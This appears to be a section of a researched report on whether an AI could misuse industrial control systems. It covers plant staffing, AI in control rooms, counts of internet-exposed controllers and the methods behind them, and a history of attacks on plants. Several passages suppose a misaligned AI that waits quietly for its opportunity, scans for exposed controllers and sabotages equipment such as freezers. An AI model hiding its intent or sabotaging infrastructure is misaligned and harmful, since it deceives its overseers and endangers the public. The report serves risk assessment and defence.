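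Plants also need people to make their ordinary products. NIST's list of typical OT staff includes plant managers, control engineers, operators, safety engineers and maintenance workers. Other workers bring in raw materials, clean tanks and take away the output. The need for people is most obvious after something breaks. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder held valves open until liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the refrigeration compressors, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. Engineers then spent most of a week rebuilding the system by hand because the replacement compressors didn't match the originals.

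In flexible machining, a computer-controlled cutting machine shapes metal according to a program, so a new program can produce a new part. NIST describes a manufacturing cell in which one controller runs the machine that works on a part and another runs a robot that handles the raw stock and finished products. Several cells can share a supervisory system. An AI that controlled these cells might well make a part that nobody had ordered.

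A "lights-out" factory goes further and runs for long stretches with nobody on the floor, but it still needs people to deliver the metal, replace worn cutting tools and free jammed parts. A cell that cuts brackets can't make the motor that goes on the bracket, or the chip that controls the motor. If an AI used the cell without permission, the owner might also notice the missing metal. An AI that wanted a few brackets would probably do better to order them like any other customer.

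Production is also harder than sabotage because many steps have to go right, while a saboteur may need only one to go wrong. Suppose making something takes 50 automatic steps, and each has a 99 percent chance of finishing without help from a person. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. For 200 steps, it falls to 13 percent. These figures are invented, and a good production line may be far more reliable, but making a robot from raw materials would take many more than 200 steps.

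An attacker has to know which commands would do damage, and that takes process knowledge, an understanding of the particular plant. Help Net Security argues that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, and that the scarce skill at the food plant was knowing that liquid refrigerant would destroy the compressors. Anyone could guess what an open inlet would do at the water tank, but a command chosen at random at a refinery might do nothing, or merely trigger a safety system and shut the plant down.

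An AI might be able to use a factory to do harm even if it couldn't operate the equipment for long. To build robots or replace its own servers, it would need to keep the factory working, so it would need either the staff or machines that can do their jobs.

### AI in the control room

An AI might not have to break in, because plant owners are starting to install AI themselves. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with other American agencies and counterparts in six countries, lists established and potential uses at each level of the Purdue model. Predictive models are typically used at Levels 0 to 3 to check for signs of failing equipment or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. Some modern PLCs run small models to spot anomalies or balance loads. Language models are typically used at Levels 4 and 5, on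 the business side, and may process data exported from the plant. The agencies don't estimate how many plants use any of these.

In most of these uses, the AI can influence staff but can't directly control the machinery. In one of the agencies' examples, a maintenance system can read the plant's data and make recommendations, but it can't change anything. An engineer can ignore a bad recommendation if she realises it is bad.

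The agencies are much warier of AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem could escalate before operators noticed it. They advise plants to limit such control unless a person is involved, and to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Such models can make things up, and their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. An AI may also be too slow for processes with strict timing.

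That last objection applies mainly to the fastest loops. An AI that adjusted the tank's set point once an hour could take a minute to decide and leave the PLC to move the valve. Better models may also make fewer mistakes. The practical case against using AI for control is therefore stronger at the bottom of the Purdue model than higher up, where one decision can affect a whole site.

Suppliers already sell some industrial devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and the agencies expect increasingly sophisticated devices with AI for engineering and modifying control. NIST also describes industrial systems in which the platform that forwards control commands may be in the plant's own data centre or in the cloud. When the platform is in the cloud, a command from outside the building would be normal, so staff could learn little from its origin alone about whether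 something was wrong.

CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant for an AI to analyse, so that the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into it. They also tell plants to ask suppliers whether a product can work without continuous internet access, and to insist on a way to turn off its AI features. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach. But the guidance is voluntary, and a plant that saves money by giving an AI more control has a reason to ignore it. A plant might also relax its limits after several years without trouble, although an AI that was waiting for its opportunity, as Karnofsky describes, would also cause no trouble during those years.

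Using AI can also make process knowledge easier to steal. A predictive model needs a lot of data about how the plant behaves, and the agencies warn that attackers could use a central store of such data to plan more precise damage. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the security company Kaspersky think industrial firms are putting their technical problems to public AI models, and expect the knowledge collected there to be used against those firms eventually. That prediction depends partly on whether the companies that run the models keep the questions and train on them.

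Finally, the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator who has spent years approving an AI's recommendations may be slow to notice a bad one, and even slower to run the plant without the AI. The agencies suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other instruments and their own senses, which at the water tank could mean climbing the ladder and looking in.

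## How many industrial systems can be reached from the internet?

Recent counts of industrial devices that answer connections from the public internet range from about 68,000 to 180,000. These counts include devices that could do no harm and leave out plants that an intruder could reach only through an office network or a supplier's connection. Nobody knows what share of the world's industrial equipment the counted devices make up.

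### How a scan finds a controller

Every machine directly on the internet has an address, and it accepts different kinds of message on different numbered ports. Companies such as Shodan and Censys send messages to addresses all over the internet, record what answers and sell access to the results. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) explains how this works for industrial equipment. The scanner sends a query to a port that a certain kind of controller normally uses and stores any reply (or "banner") in a database. Customers can search the database by make of controller or by place, without contacting the devices themselves.

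Many controllers from the American company Rockwell Automation use EtherNet/IP, an industrial protocol like Modbus. According to Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026), these controllers send their model and the version of their built-in software to anyone who asks, without requiring a password. Someone who knows of a flaw in an old version can look for controllers that still run that version. Shodan doesn't match industrial devices to known flaws, so users have to do that themselves, though a program could automate it.

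Scanners also take screenshots. Rodda and Mavroudis note that some now use machine learning to recognise what the screenshots show, so a customer can search for operator screens left open to the internet. Before that, somebody had to look through the pictures. All this costs little and requires only an internet connection, so an AI without a body could do it as easily as a person.

### What a reply doesn't show

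A reply shows only that something at the address answered as an industrial device would. It may not be a real device, and a real one may not accept commands from strangers or control anything important.

Some of the devices are decoys, or honeypots, that security researchers put on the internet to watch how attackers behave. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, describes 42 supposed Rockwell controllers in the United States that all had the same serial number, 0xdead1337, and ran on rented cloud servers. Counting them would inflate the total for that family of controllers by more than a third.

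Scanning companies label the decoys they recognise, but they probably miss many. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, found that Censys had labelled only 307 of 106,200 devices as decoys, and he thought the real number was much higher. *Time-to-Lie* (2024) describes a way to find more of them using the number in each network message that limits how far it can travel. Many decoys start this number at a different value from the real controllers they imitate.

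The device directly reachable from the internet is often a modem, which forwards messages to the controller behind it. Cheek found that just over a third of the 4,131 hosts Censys had identified as Rockwell equipment ran management software from two makers of cellular modems. These modems still provide a route to the controller, and an owner who secures only the controller may leave that route open.

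A real controller may also reject commands sent over the internet. Forescout (2026), a security company, says that an exposed EtherNet/IP connection may let a stranger change settings or only read information, depending on how the owner has configured it. Some controllers also have a key switch that can block changes, and Censys says no EtherNet/IP message can override its "Run" position. Other devices have little that a stranger could control. For example, Rodda and Mavroudis's count includes the protocol that ships' GPS receivers use to report their position.

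Many exposed devices are in ordinary buildings. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) counted 40,200 installations of Niagara, a system for managing heating, lighting and security, in March 2026, equal to about 30 percent of all the industrial hosts Censys finds worldwide. A scan might not distinguish a hospital's ventilation system, where a shutdown could be serious, from the lights in an empty office. A controller might pump water to a town or to a fountain, and Cheek points out that a scan can't show what process it runs.

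### Hosts, services and addresses

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives an average of about 134,000 exposed industrial hosts in early 2026, up roughly 4 percent from about 129,000 in 2024. A host is a machine at one internet address. The first published figure for 2026 was 138,000, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in July. By late August, Censys (2026) had rechecked the hosts and removed some that were probably not industrial devices. This lowered the growth since 2024 from 7 percent to 4 percent, so nearly half of the original rise may not have been real.

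Two years earlier, Censys published a larger number in its press release *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024), but that was a count of services, and one host can run several. For example, a controller that answers both Modbus and EtherNet/IP messages is one host with two services. The number of exposed hosts has risen since then. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reported the 145,000 services as "systems", which could easily mislead readers into thinking that exposure has fallen by 11,000.

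The definition of an industrial device makes an even bigger difference. In April 2024, Kopriva found 237,200 devices on Censys using its broad definition, and 106,200 when he searched only for the most common industrial protocols. The totals that month were 111,100 on Shodan and 61,700 from Shadowserver, a non-profit scanning organisation. He traced most of the difference between Shadowserver and the others to the Modbus protocol. Censys detected 54,770 Modbus devices and Shadowserver only about 6,300, so Shadowserver's total may leave out many real devices.

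The highest of the recent counts comes from the security company Bitsight, whose *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports that around 180,000 addresses a month answered on 15 industrial protocols during 2025. Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 devices, also by searching for 15 protocols, but not the same 15. Their list leaves out the Niagara building system, which together with Modbus makes up about half of Umbelino's total. Umbelino's monthly count may also include the same device twice if its address changed during the month.

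| Count | Date | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver, in Kopriva | April 2024 | Devices | 61,700 |
| Shodan, in Kopriva | April 2024 | Devices | 111,100 |
| Censys | November 2024 | Services | Over 145,000 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published 2025 | Devices on 15 protocols | 68,243 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Addresses in a month, on 15 protocols (a partly different list) | About 180,000 |
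| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts | About 134,000 |

### Four counts of the same controllers

Counts of one company's exposed controllers can differ widely even when taken days apart. Several security companies counted exposed Rockwell controllers in the summer of 2026, after the FBI and EPA warned that attackers were targeting them at American water utilities. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reported 4,148 Rockwell hosts worldwide on 30 July, down from 5,219 on 7 April, with 2,945 of the July total in the United States. Four days later, Forescout searched Shodan and found 4,407, with 2,844 in the United States. Cheek, of the security company Flare, also searched Shodan at about that time but found only 1,610 in the United States.

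Part of the reason is how each company searched. Forescout looked for Rockwell's name in the devices' replies, whereas Cheek relied on the product label that Shodan attaches to them. A controller that Shodan failed to label could therefore appear in Forescout's results but not in Cheek's. Counting everything that answers on the usual Rockwell port would overcount the controllers. Shodan lists 62,060 American hosts that do, including web servers, home routers and a webcam.

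The count also depends on how long a survey runs. After removing decoys, Cheek counted 1,512 American controllers in a single collection but 2,810 over a month. He checked whether the extra ones were the same devices at new addresses, and only 28 out of 2,623 had moved. The rest seem to go offline and return as their mobile connections drop. Umbelino says that industrial devices change address often, so this may vary between countries or carriers. Censys's worldwide count fell by about a fifth between April and July, which could mean that owners disconnected their controllers or that more of them happened to be offline on the second date.

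Finally, one site may have many addresses. In one case, 19 hosts with neighbouring addresses on the same carrier gave matching replies, which suggests a single installation. Cheek grouped a sample of 434 American hosts in this way and got 285 groups, or about one for every 1.52 hosts. Applied to the Censys figure, that gives:

2,945 hosts ÷ 1.52 ≈ 1,900 installations

The correction may be too large, because the sample wasn't random and neighbouring addresses tend to appear together in search results. It may also be too small, because one site can use several carriers. Older controllers are missing from the Rockwell counts because they use a different protocol. When Cheek searched for that protocol, he found 41 American hosts, 34 of which weren't in those counts.

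### Is exposure falling?

The best evidence that exposure has fallen is for Rockwell equipment. Forescout's historical data from Shodan show 7,814 exposed controllers in March 2020 and 4,169 in June 2026, a drop of 47 percent. The count rose to 4,407 by August, still far below the peak. Censys's March 2026 study also found decreases since the previous June in all four products it followed, from 3 percent for controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics to 31 percent for a fuel-station system, of which only 123 were exposed at the start.

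Total exposure hasn't fallen in the same way. Kopriva found about 30,000 more devices in April 2024 than in May 2021. Umbelino's count for the 13 protocols he had followed since 2024 peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000. The total may have held steady partly because decreases in some places offset increases in others. Europe's share of the hosts in Censys's data fell from 36.5 to 32 percent between 2024 and 2026, while Asia's rose from 22 to 25 percent.

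Most of these numbers come from companies that sell protection against the danger they are measuring. Flare's analysis includes an advertisement for its own monitoring service. Large totals therefore need close scrutiny, but they can still be useful. Censys removed thousands of doubtful hosts from its count, Forescout published the 47 percent fall, and Flare mainly argues that other companies overcount installations. Rodda and Mavroudis work for a government agency and a research institute, though they took their data from Shodan, which is also a business.

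### Why owners don't get a warning

When researchers find an exposed controller, they can try to warn whoever runs it. This is often impossible for equipment on a mobile network, because the public record for its internet address usually names the telephone company. That company can't reconfigure its customer's equipment, and the customer may never hear about the problem. Censys finds about 70 percent of exposed industrial hosts on consumer and mobile networks, a share that has been stable for two and a half years.

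Location doesn't help much either. Cheek found that many Verizon devices appear to be in a handful of towns where the carrier's traffic joins the wider internet, which may be far from the equipment. Forescout had better clues for 15 hosts in Eagan, Minnesota. The hosts had neighbouring addresses, similar serial numbers and identical GPS coordinates. The city's water utility has 20 wells that might need such controllers, but Forescout still couldn't confirm that the hosts belonged to the utility.

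An attacker who wanted to damage one particular plant would have the same difficulty, but one willing to damage any plant would not. According to Censys, many past victims of Iranian groups seem to have been targets of opportunity. An AI trying to cause general disruption could similarly choose whichever controllers responded. It might also be able to reuse what it learned at one site, because, as Umbelino points out, a contractor who leaves equipment exposed there has probably configured it the same way at others.

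### Plants that scans miss

An intruder may be able to reach a controller that isn't directly accessible from the internet. In one of the attacks that Rodda and Mavroudis describe, the intruder breaks into an exposed office computer, moves through the office network and finds an engineering workstation that is also on the plant's network. From there she can send commands to the controllers. An internet scan would show only the office computer, which looks like millions of others.

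Some industrial plants are still "air-gapped", meaning that their networks have no connection to any other, but surveys suggest that it would be a mistake to assume this about any plant without checking. People sometimes say that air gaps make such attacks impossible, which was more accurate in the past. *Time-to-Lie* says that designers of older systems often kept them off the internet and relied on their obscurity for protection.

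The security company Dragos assesses industrial networks for clients. Its report *Launched* (2026) reports poor separation between office and plant networks in 81 percent of its assessments. It also reports that 73 percent of all the incidents the company has handled involved stolen or misused logins for a virtual private network (VPN) or a jump host. A VPN is an encrypted connection into a private network, and a jump host is a computer that outside staff have to go through to reach the plant, so a plant with no outside connection would have neither.

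Those two percentages don't apply to plants in general, because companies that pay for an assessment may take security more seriously than most or may already know they have a problem. The second figure also comes only from cases where something went wrong, so it measures how intruders usually got in at Dragos's clients rather than how many plants have remote access.

*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, covers a wider group. Of its 330 respondents, 22 percent reported a security incident in their industrial systems in the past year, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. If all 330 answered, that half amounts to only about 36 organisations. Only 17 percent said they had no cloud services in their industrial or office systems, but this is poor evidence that the others lack air gaps,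 because a company can keep its payroll in the cloud and its controllers on a separate network.

Thirty-one percent of respondents had no formal central list of the ways into their industrial systems from outside, or no list at all. A manager at such a company might wrongly believe that the plant was air-gapped. CISA warned in July 2026 that contractors and suppliers install cellular modems that nobody records and routine scans miss. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) advises water utilities to ask their suppliers what they have installed and to check more than once, since a modem may be offline during the first check.

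Remote access can be safe if the plant controls it well. Most plants seem to have some basic protections, but no more than 13 percent of respondents to the SANS survey had fully introduced more advanced ones, such as recording remote sessions or approving each session as it happens. Six in ten blamed a lack of money, time or staff, and nearly half said old equipment was incompatible.

Few plants would be sure to notice an intruder who got through. In the SANS survey, 20 percent of respondents had full visibility of activity at Level 3 of the Purdue model, where staff supervise a whole site, and 10 percent had it at Level 2, where the operator screens are. Dragos found adequate monitoring of industrial networks in 46 percent of its assessments. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says that fewer than 10 percent of such networks worldwide have any monitoring. The lower figure may be closer to the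 truth for plants that never hire a security company, but it must be an estimate, since nobody has inspected every plant in the world.

### The missing total

For the same reason, nobody can say what proportion of industrial equipment is exposed. Censys's 134,000 hosts would be about 13 percent of the world's industrial devices if there were a million of them, but about 0.13 percent if there were 100 million. Umbelino notes that the total is rarely known even for one country, and that large companies struggle to keep a complete list of their own equipment.

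Without a total, a list of exposed addresses doesn't show what share of a country's water works or power stations an attacker could reach. That matters little to a town whose pumps are already exposed, but more for the risk of a national catastrophe, because an attacker would have to disrupt a large share of them to cause one.

Umbelino tries to get around the problem by comparing the number of exposed devices in each country with the energy its industry uses. By his figures, Portugal has 1,100 exposures and uses 86 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, while the United Kingdom has 2,600 and uses 814 TWh. That is about 13 exposures per TWh in Portugal and 3 in the United Kingdom, so Portugal looks worse although its total is lower. He admits the measure is rough. One steelworks can use as much energy as many small factories, which may have far more controllers between them.

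## What physical damage have attacks on industrial systems done?

Attackers working over computer networks have destroyed uranium centrifuges and freezer compressors, cut off electricity to a few hundred thousand customers and spoiled the food in hundreds of supermarkets. No public report links a death to any of the attacks described below, and most of the services they interrupted came back within days. People carried out all of these attacks, and nobody has documented a role for AI in them, although one investigator suspects AI played a part in one case.

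### From Natanz to Lviv

According to TechTarget's *News brief*, attackers used Stuxnet, a self-copying program, as early as 2009, a year before it was discovered, and it destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the program in on a USB stick or a laptop, probably without knowing it. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges, after which it went on enriching uranium.

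Most experts believe the United States and Israel were responsible for Stuxnet. The attackers knew exactly what equipment Natanz used, and they reportedly practised on centrifuges of the same type. An AI with no laboratory or helpers could not have practised this way, so Stuxnet is poor evidence of what network access can do on its own.

The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 is better evidence. Intruders got into three regional electricity companies through emails with infected attachments, then spent months stealing passwords and studying the control rooms. They then used the operators' own screens to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations, and some 225,000 customers lost power. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored the supply within about six hours. But the intruders had wrecked the devices linking the substations to the control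 rooms, so the companies had to run part of the network manually for months.

A year later, another attack cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. This time the attackers had written a program, known as Industroyer, that could send commands directly to grid equipment. Staff again restored the power by hand. Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect the lines, so that equipment might be damaged when staff reconnected the power, but had failed because of a programming error.

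In 2017, intruders attacked the safety system at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They had apparently been in the company's network since 2014, and they wrote a program, Triton, for the model of safety controller that the plant used. Somebody had left the controllers' key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. If the intruders had quietly disabled the controllers, a later fault could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. Instead, their mistakes caused the controllers to shut the plant down safely, twice, and the second shutdown led to the intruders' discovery. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute.

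The attack that cut off heating in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024 used less sophisticated tools. Dragos found that attackers had sent Modbus messages to a district heating company's controllers, making them report false measurements. More than 600 apartment buildings went without heating for almost two days in freezing weather while engineers fixed the system. The attackers had probably entered through a router about nine months earlier.

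### A Polish power station reached through a wind farm

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. CERT Polska, a national team that handles such incidents, investigated. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* likens the attacks to arson because the intruders seemed to want only to destroy.

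The intruders got into the wind and solar farms' systems through remote-access devices that required only a password. Many of the machines inside still had default passwords. The intruders disabled the equipment that connected the farms to the grid companies. The companies could then no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska thinks the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Even the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

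The larger of the two plants heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Someone had been exploring its network since the spring, particularly the industrial controls, though CERT Polska couldn't confirm that it was the same intruder throughout. The attack used a program that destroys data, but the plant's security software blocked the program.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruder from a wind farm into a private mobile network run by the grid company, and from there to a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The controller wasn't exposed to the internet, so no internet scan would have found it. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that had used such a route, but many private mobile networks have the same weakness.

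The intruder spent a week looking around, then came back on 29 December, stopped several controllers and set passwords on them to keep the staff out. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down at about seven in the morning. Half an hour later, the operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups while the intruder was still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity.

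CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group associated with the FSB, Russia's security service. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that some companies suspect Sandworm, a different Russian group.

### Water works in seven American states

Attackers reached more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, and others in six more states (Shea, 2026, *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*). American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably responsible (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*). According to Censys's summary of CISA's alert, attackers found controllers exposed to the internet and changed their passwords or network addresses, so staff could no longer use them.

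A cyberattack briefly shut down the town of Braham's whole water plant. CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant* reports that there was no physical damage and that staff had the plant running again less than two hours after the city announced the outage. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Braham asked residents to use as little water as possible in the meantime. But the state health department told FOX 9's *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack* that it knew of no town asking people to change how they used their drinking water. Both could be true if Braham was worried about running short of water rather than about its safety.

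In Plymouth, a larger city, the attack cut communications with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and staff ran them by hand until the links worked again a few days later. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which kept operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). But Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) reports that attackers did affect the water pressure in some towns, where officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution because low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes.

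The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Even if all seven states had lost 30 systems each, those 210 systems would be about 0.14 percent of the total.

*Canada Warns of Cyberattacks Targeting Industrial Control Systems* (Underhill, 2025) describes three milder cases in Canada in 2025. Intruders changed the water pressure in one community, set off false alarms in an oil and gas company's tank gauge, and altered temperature and humidity readings at a grain silo.

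### Freezers

An Israeli food producer lost its refrigeration compressors in a cyberattack in May 2026. According to KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), the office printers began producing threatening messages, a program tried to wipe the company's computers, and an engineer then smelled smoke from the freezers. During the night, the intruders had changed the safety limits, switched off the alerts and locked out the staff. The plant stood idle for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad.

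Omri Segev Moyal, whose company Profero handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a group of Iranian military hackers. A small Israeli grocery chain seems to have lost frozen food in a similar way in March, so the attackers may have practised there.

On the night of 11 October, attackers used the internet to reach refrigeration controls in supermarkets across France and set them to defrost constantly. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* quotes a manager near Bordeaux whose cold room reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers, and reports fires at other shops. The head of Intermarché, one of the chains affected, expected losses of tens of millions of euros.

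The retailers' early figures were 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and nearly 100 Coopérative U shops. IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Freezers Hit 50°C in Europe-Wide Cyber-Attack* later put the total at about 700. Some of the difference may come from other chains, since Leclerc, Carrefour and Monoprix also had losses.

A second wave followed on 1 and 2 November in at least nine other European countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe*. It reached fewer shops in each chain. Carrefour had trouble at about 15 of its 700 Belgian outlets. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* reports trouble at 23 shops of the Swedish chain ICA, all of which had connected their equipment outside the company's central network. Eight of them had to throw food away. A Belgian installer said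 most of its customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack. The precaution seems to have worked for the shops that took it, but three weeks was too short for every shop to switch.

| Attack | Route in | Known preparation | Physical effect | How long, and how it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, from 2009 | USB stick or laptop | Detailed plans, tests on real centrifuges | About 1,000 centrifuges destroyed | Iran replaced them |
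| Ukraine, 2015 | Infected emails | Months inside the network | 225,000 customers without power | Up to six hours; crews closed breakers by hand |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Office network | Purpose-built program | A fifth of the city's supply lost | About an hour; staff switched by hand |
| Triton, 2017 | Office network | About three years, purpose-built program | Two plant shutdowns | Safety system stopped the plant; owners restarted it |
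| Lviv, 2024 | Probably a router | About nine months | 600 buildings without heating | Almost two days; engineers repaired the settings |
| Smaller Polish plant, 2025 | Wind farm, then a private mobile network | A week inside the plant | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Short outage; staff reloaded backups |
| Israeli food plant, 2026 | Vulnerable controllers | Possible practice on a grocery chain | Compressors destroyed, food spoiled | Over a week; new parts from abroad |
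| US water systems, 2026 | Internet-exposed controllers | Not public | Plants offline, pressure changes | Hours to days, longer in places; manual operation |
| French supermarkets, 2026 | Internet-exposed controllers | Not public | Food spoiled, some fires and floods | Overnight; technicians repaired each site |

### Is knowledge what attackers lack?

Kaspersky's researchers surveyed about forty incidents in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached any machinery. They describe many modern attempts to interfere with industrial equipment as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security's article on process knowledge, which draws on the survey, concludes that whether an attack is a nuisance or destructive depends on whether the attackers understand the equipment.

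Stuxnet fits this well, and so does fast16, a sabotage program from about 2005. Fast16 corrupted the results of engineering simulations rather than acting on machines directly. It altered only simulations relevant to nuclear weapons, so whoever wrote it must have understood weapon design.

Help Net Security also cites a far less capable program, ZionSiphon, which was aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace found that it was supposed to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but the code for this would only have added text to a file. That code never ran, because an error in the program's check for a target made it delete itself, though the part that copied it onto USB sticks did work.

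ZionSiphon is weaker evidence for the importance of process knowledge than it looks. Its unwritten part does suggest that its authors knew more about spreading a program than about running a waterworks, but they may have left that part out because they abandoned the program or released it half-finished. An ordinary programming mistake also stopped ZionSiphon before the missing part mattered, and a chemical engineer could have made the same mistake.

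Several successful attacks needed very little of that knowledge. The intruder at the smaller Polish plant told the controllers to stop, a standard function that works much the same way whether the controller runs a turbine or a conveyor belt. Some of the intruder's groundwork was also poor: they failed to connect to certain motor drives, probably after looking for them in the wrong place. In Minnesota, changing a password was enough to take away the operators' control, whatever the controller was for.

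The French supermarkets are an even harder case for the argument, because the attackers there caused large losses as well as an interruption. Freezers need a defrost setting, and anyone who has owned a freezer knows that leaving it on all night will spoil the food. An attacker with access to a machine doesn't need an engineer if one of the machine's normal settings can do harm.

Help Net Security treats the attack on the Israeli compressors as the work of people who understood refrigeration, but Moyal told KJZZ that the intruders first tried simple things and then bombarded the system with different settings until a compressor broke, so fast that "it wasn't human". He suspects they had help from AI. Speed alone doesn't show that, since an ordinary script can also try hundreds of settings in a few minutes. But if he is right about the trial and error, the attackers in the best recent example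 of process knowledge may have relied on persistence instead.

Trial and error works only if the failed attempts don't reveal the attacker. At the food plant, they could go unnoticed because the alerts were off and it was the middle of the night. The intruders at the Saudi plant had far more expertise, but their mistakes made the safety controllers shut everything down and eventually led to the intruders' discovery. The food plant's freezers evidently lacked a protective device that couldn't be changed remotely, comparable to the float switch on a water tank.

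Attackers do need process knowledge to break well-protected equipment or defeat a safety system, but access has often been enough to stop a service or misuse a machine through its own settings. An AI that knew only what is in the manuals might therefore be able to copy the French attack more easily than Stuxnet. Attackers have begun using AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, as in an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and in an AI-written attack script that US officials warned about in August 2026.

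### Recovery by hand

In the quickest recoveries in the table, staff were nearby or could drive to the site, the machinery was intact, and there was some way to run it without the computers. The operators in Poland also had backup copies of the controllers' programs. Without these backups, they would have had to work out what each controller was supposed to do before restarting the turbine.

An early warning helped in Minnesota, where the state detected the first attack on the Sunday and could alert other towns with similar equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026) reports that automatic alerts early in the French attack let some shops save part of their stock. The manager near Bordeaux thinks the attack on his shop began at 11 in the evening, but nobody noticed until a delivery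 driver found the flood at 4 in the morning. That would have left frozen fish at temperatures of up to 50°C for five hours.

Manual operation doesn't help once the machinery itself has broken, as the compressors at the Israeli plant had. Lviv's boilers and pipes were intact, but engineers still needed almost two days to restore heating, and a delay that long matters more in winter.

An attacker who reached enough sites at once could keep some of them out of service until technicians got to them, even without breaking anything. Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (2026) reports that one company's technicians in Belgium spent all night and the next morning disconnecting freezers from the network. The company's chief executive said that a thorough repair would also require physical changes to the units.

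Several attackers also tried to slow recovery. In Poland, in Minnesota and in Ukraine in 2015, they disabled communications or locked staff out of their own equipment. The attackers in Kyiv in 2016 went further and apparently wanted the staff's own repair work to cause the damage. That blackout lasted an hour, but if the code had been better written, staff might have had to wait weeks for new equipment.

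### Attacks that nobody reports, and attacks that nobody makes

Waterfall Security, which counts publicly reported cyberattacks with physical consequences, found only 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. One attack can affect many sites. Waterfall counted 1,015 affected sites in 2024, up from 412 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *OT systems are strategic targets in global power struggles* (2025).

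Most of these attacks never touched an industrial controller. Among the 2024 attacks whose course Waterfall could reconstruct, only 13 percent directly affected the systems that run machinery. The rest stopped physical work in some other way, usually because a company couldn't operate without its office computers. On the day of the French freezer attack, for example, several Dutch warehouses of the Albert Heijn supermarket chain stopped work after its parent company took some systems offline to protect them. If the proportion was the same in 2025, about seven of the 57 attacks reached the controls:

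57 × 0.13 ≈ 7

The true number is probably higher, because some victims never find out that they were attacked. Contractors were doing maintenance at the smaller Polish plant on the day of the attack, so the owner assumed they had caused the shutdown by mistake and reported it only for information. CERT Polska investigated further because it knew about the other attacks that day, and it still needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. Without those other attacks, the shutdown might have been recorded as human error.

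Other victims know what happened but say little about it. In August 2026, freezers failed at several shops on American military bases, apparently because somebody had set them to defrost. The Pentagon has called this a "possible refrigeration disruption" and hasn't said whether hackers caused it. Hackers reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days, but the public learned of it only when The Telegraph published the story weeks later. Sabin notes that the type of plant is still unknown. New American disclosure rules may have made companies more careful about what they reveal, because lawyers now get involved earlier.

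Attackers' desire for publicity also skews the record in the other direction. Cyber Isnaad Front made a video about its attack on Israeli supermarkets, and Canadian officials say the people tampering with industrial equipment in Canada want media attention. Such groups have good reason to publicize and exaggerate their attacks, while a spy service that has gained access to a power station would want to keep it secret.

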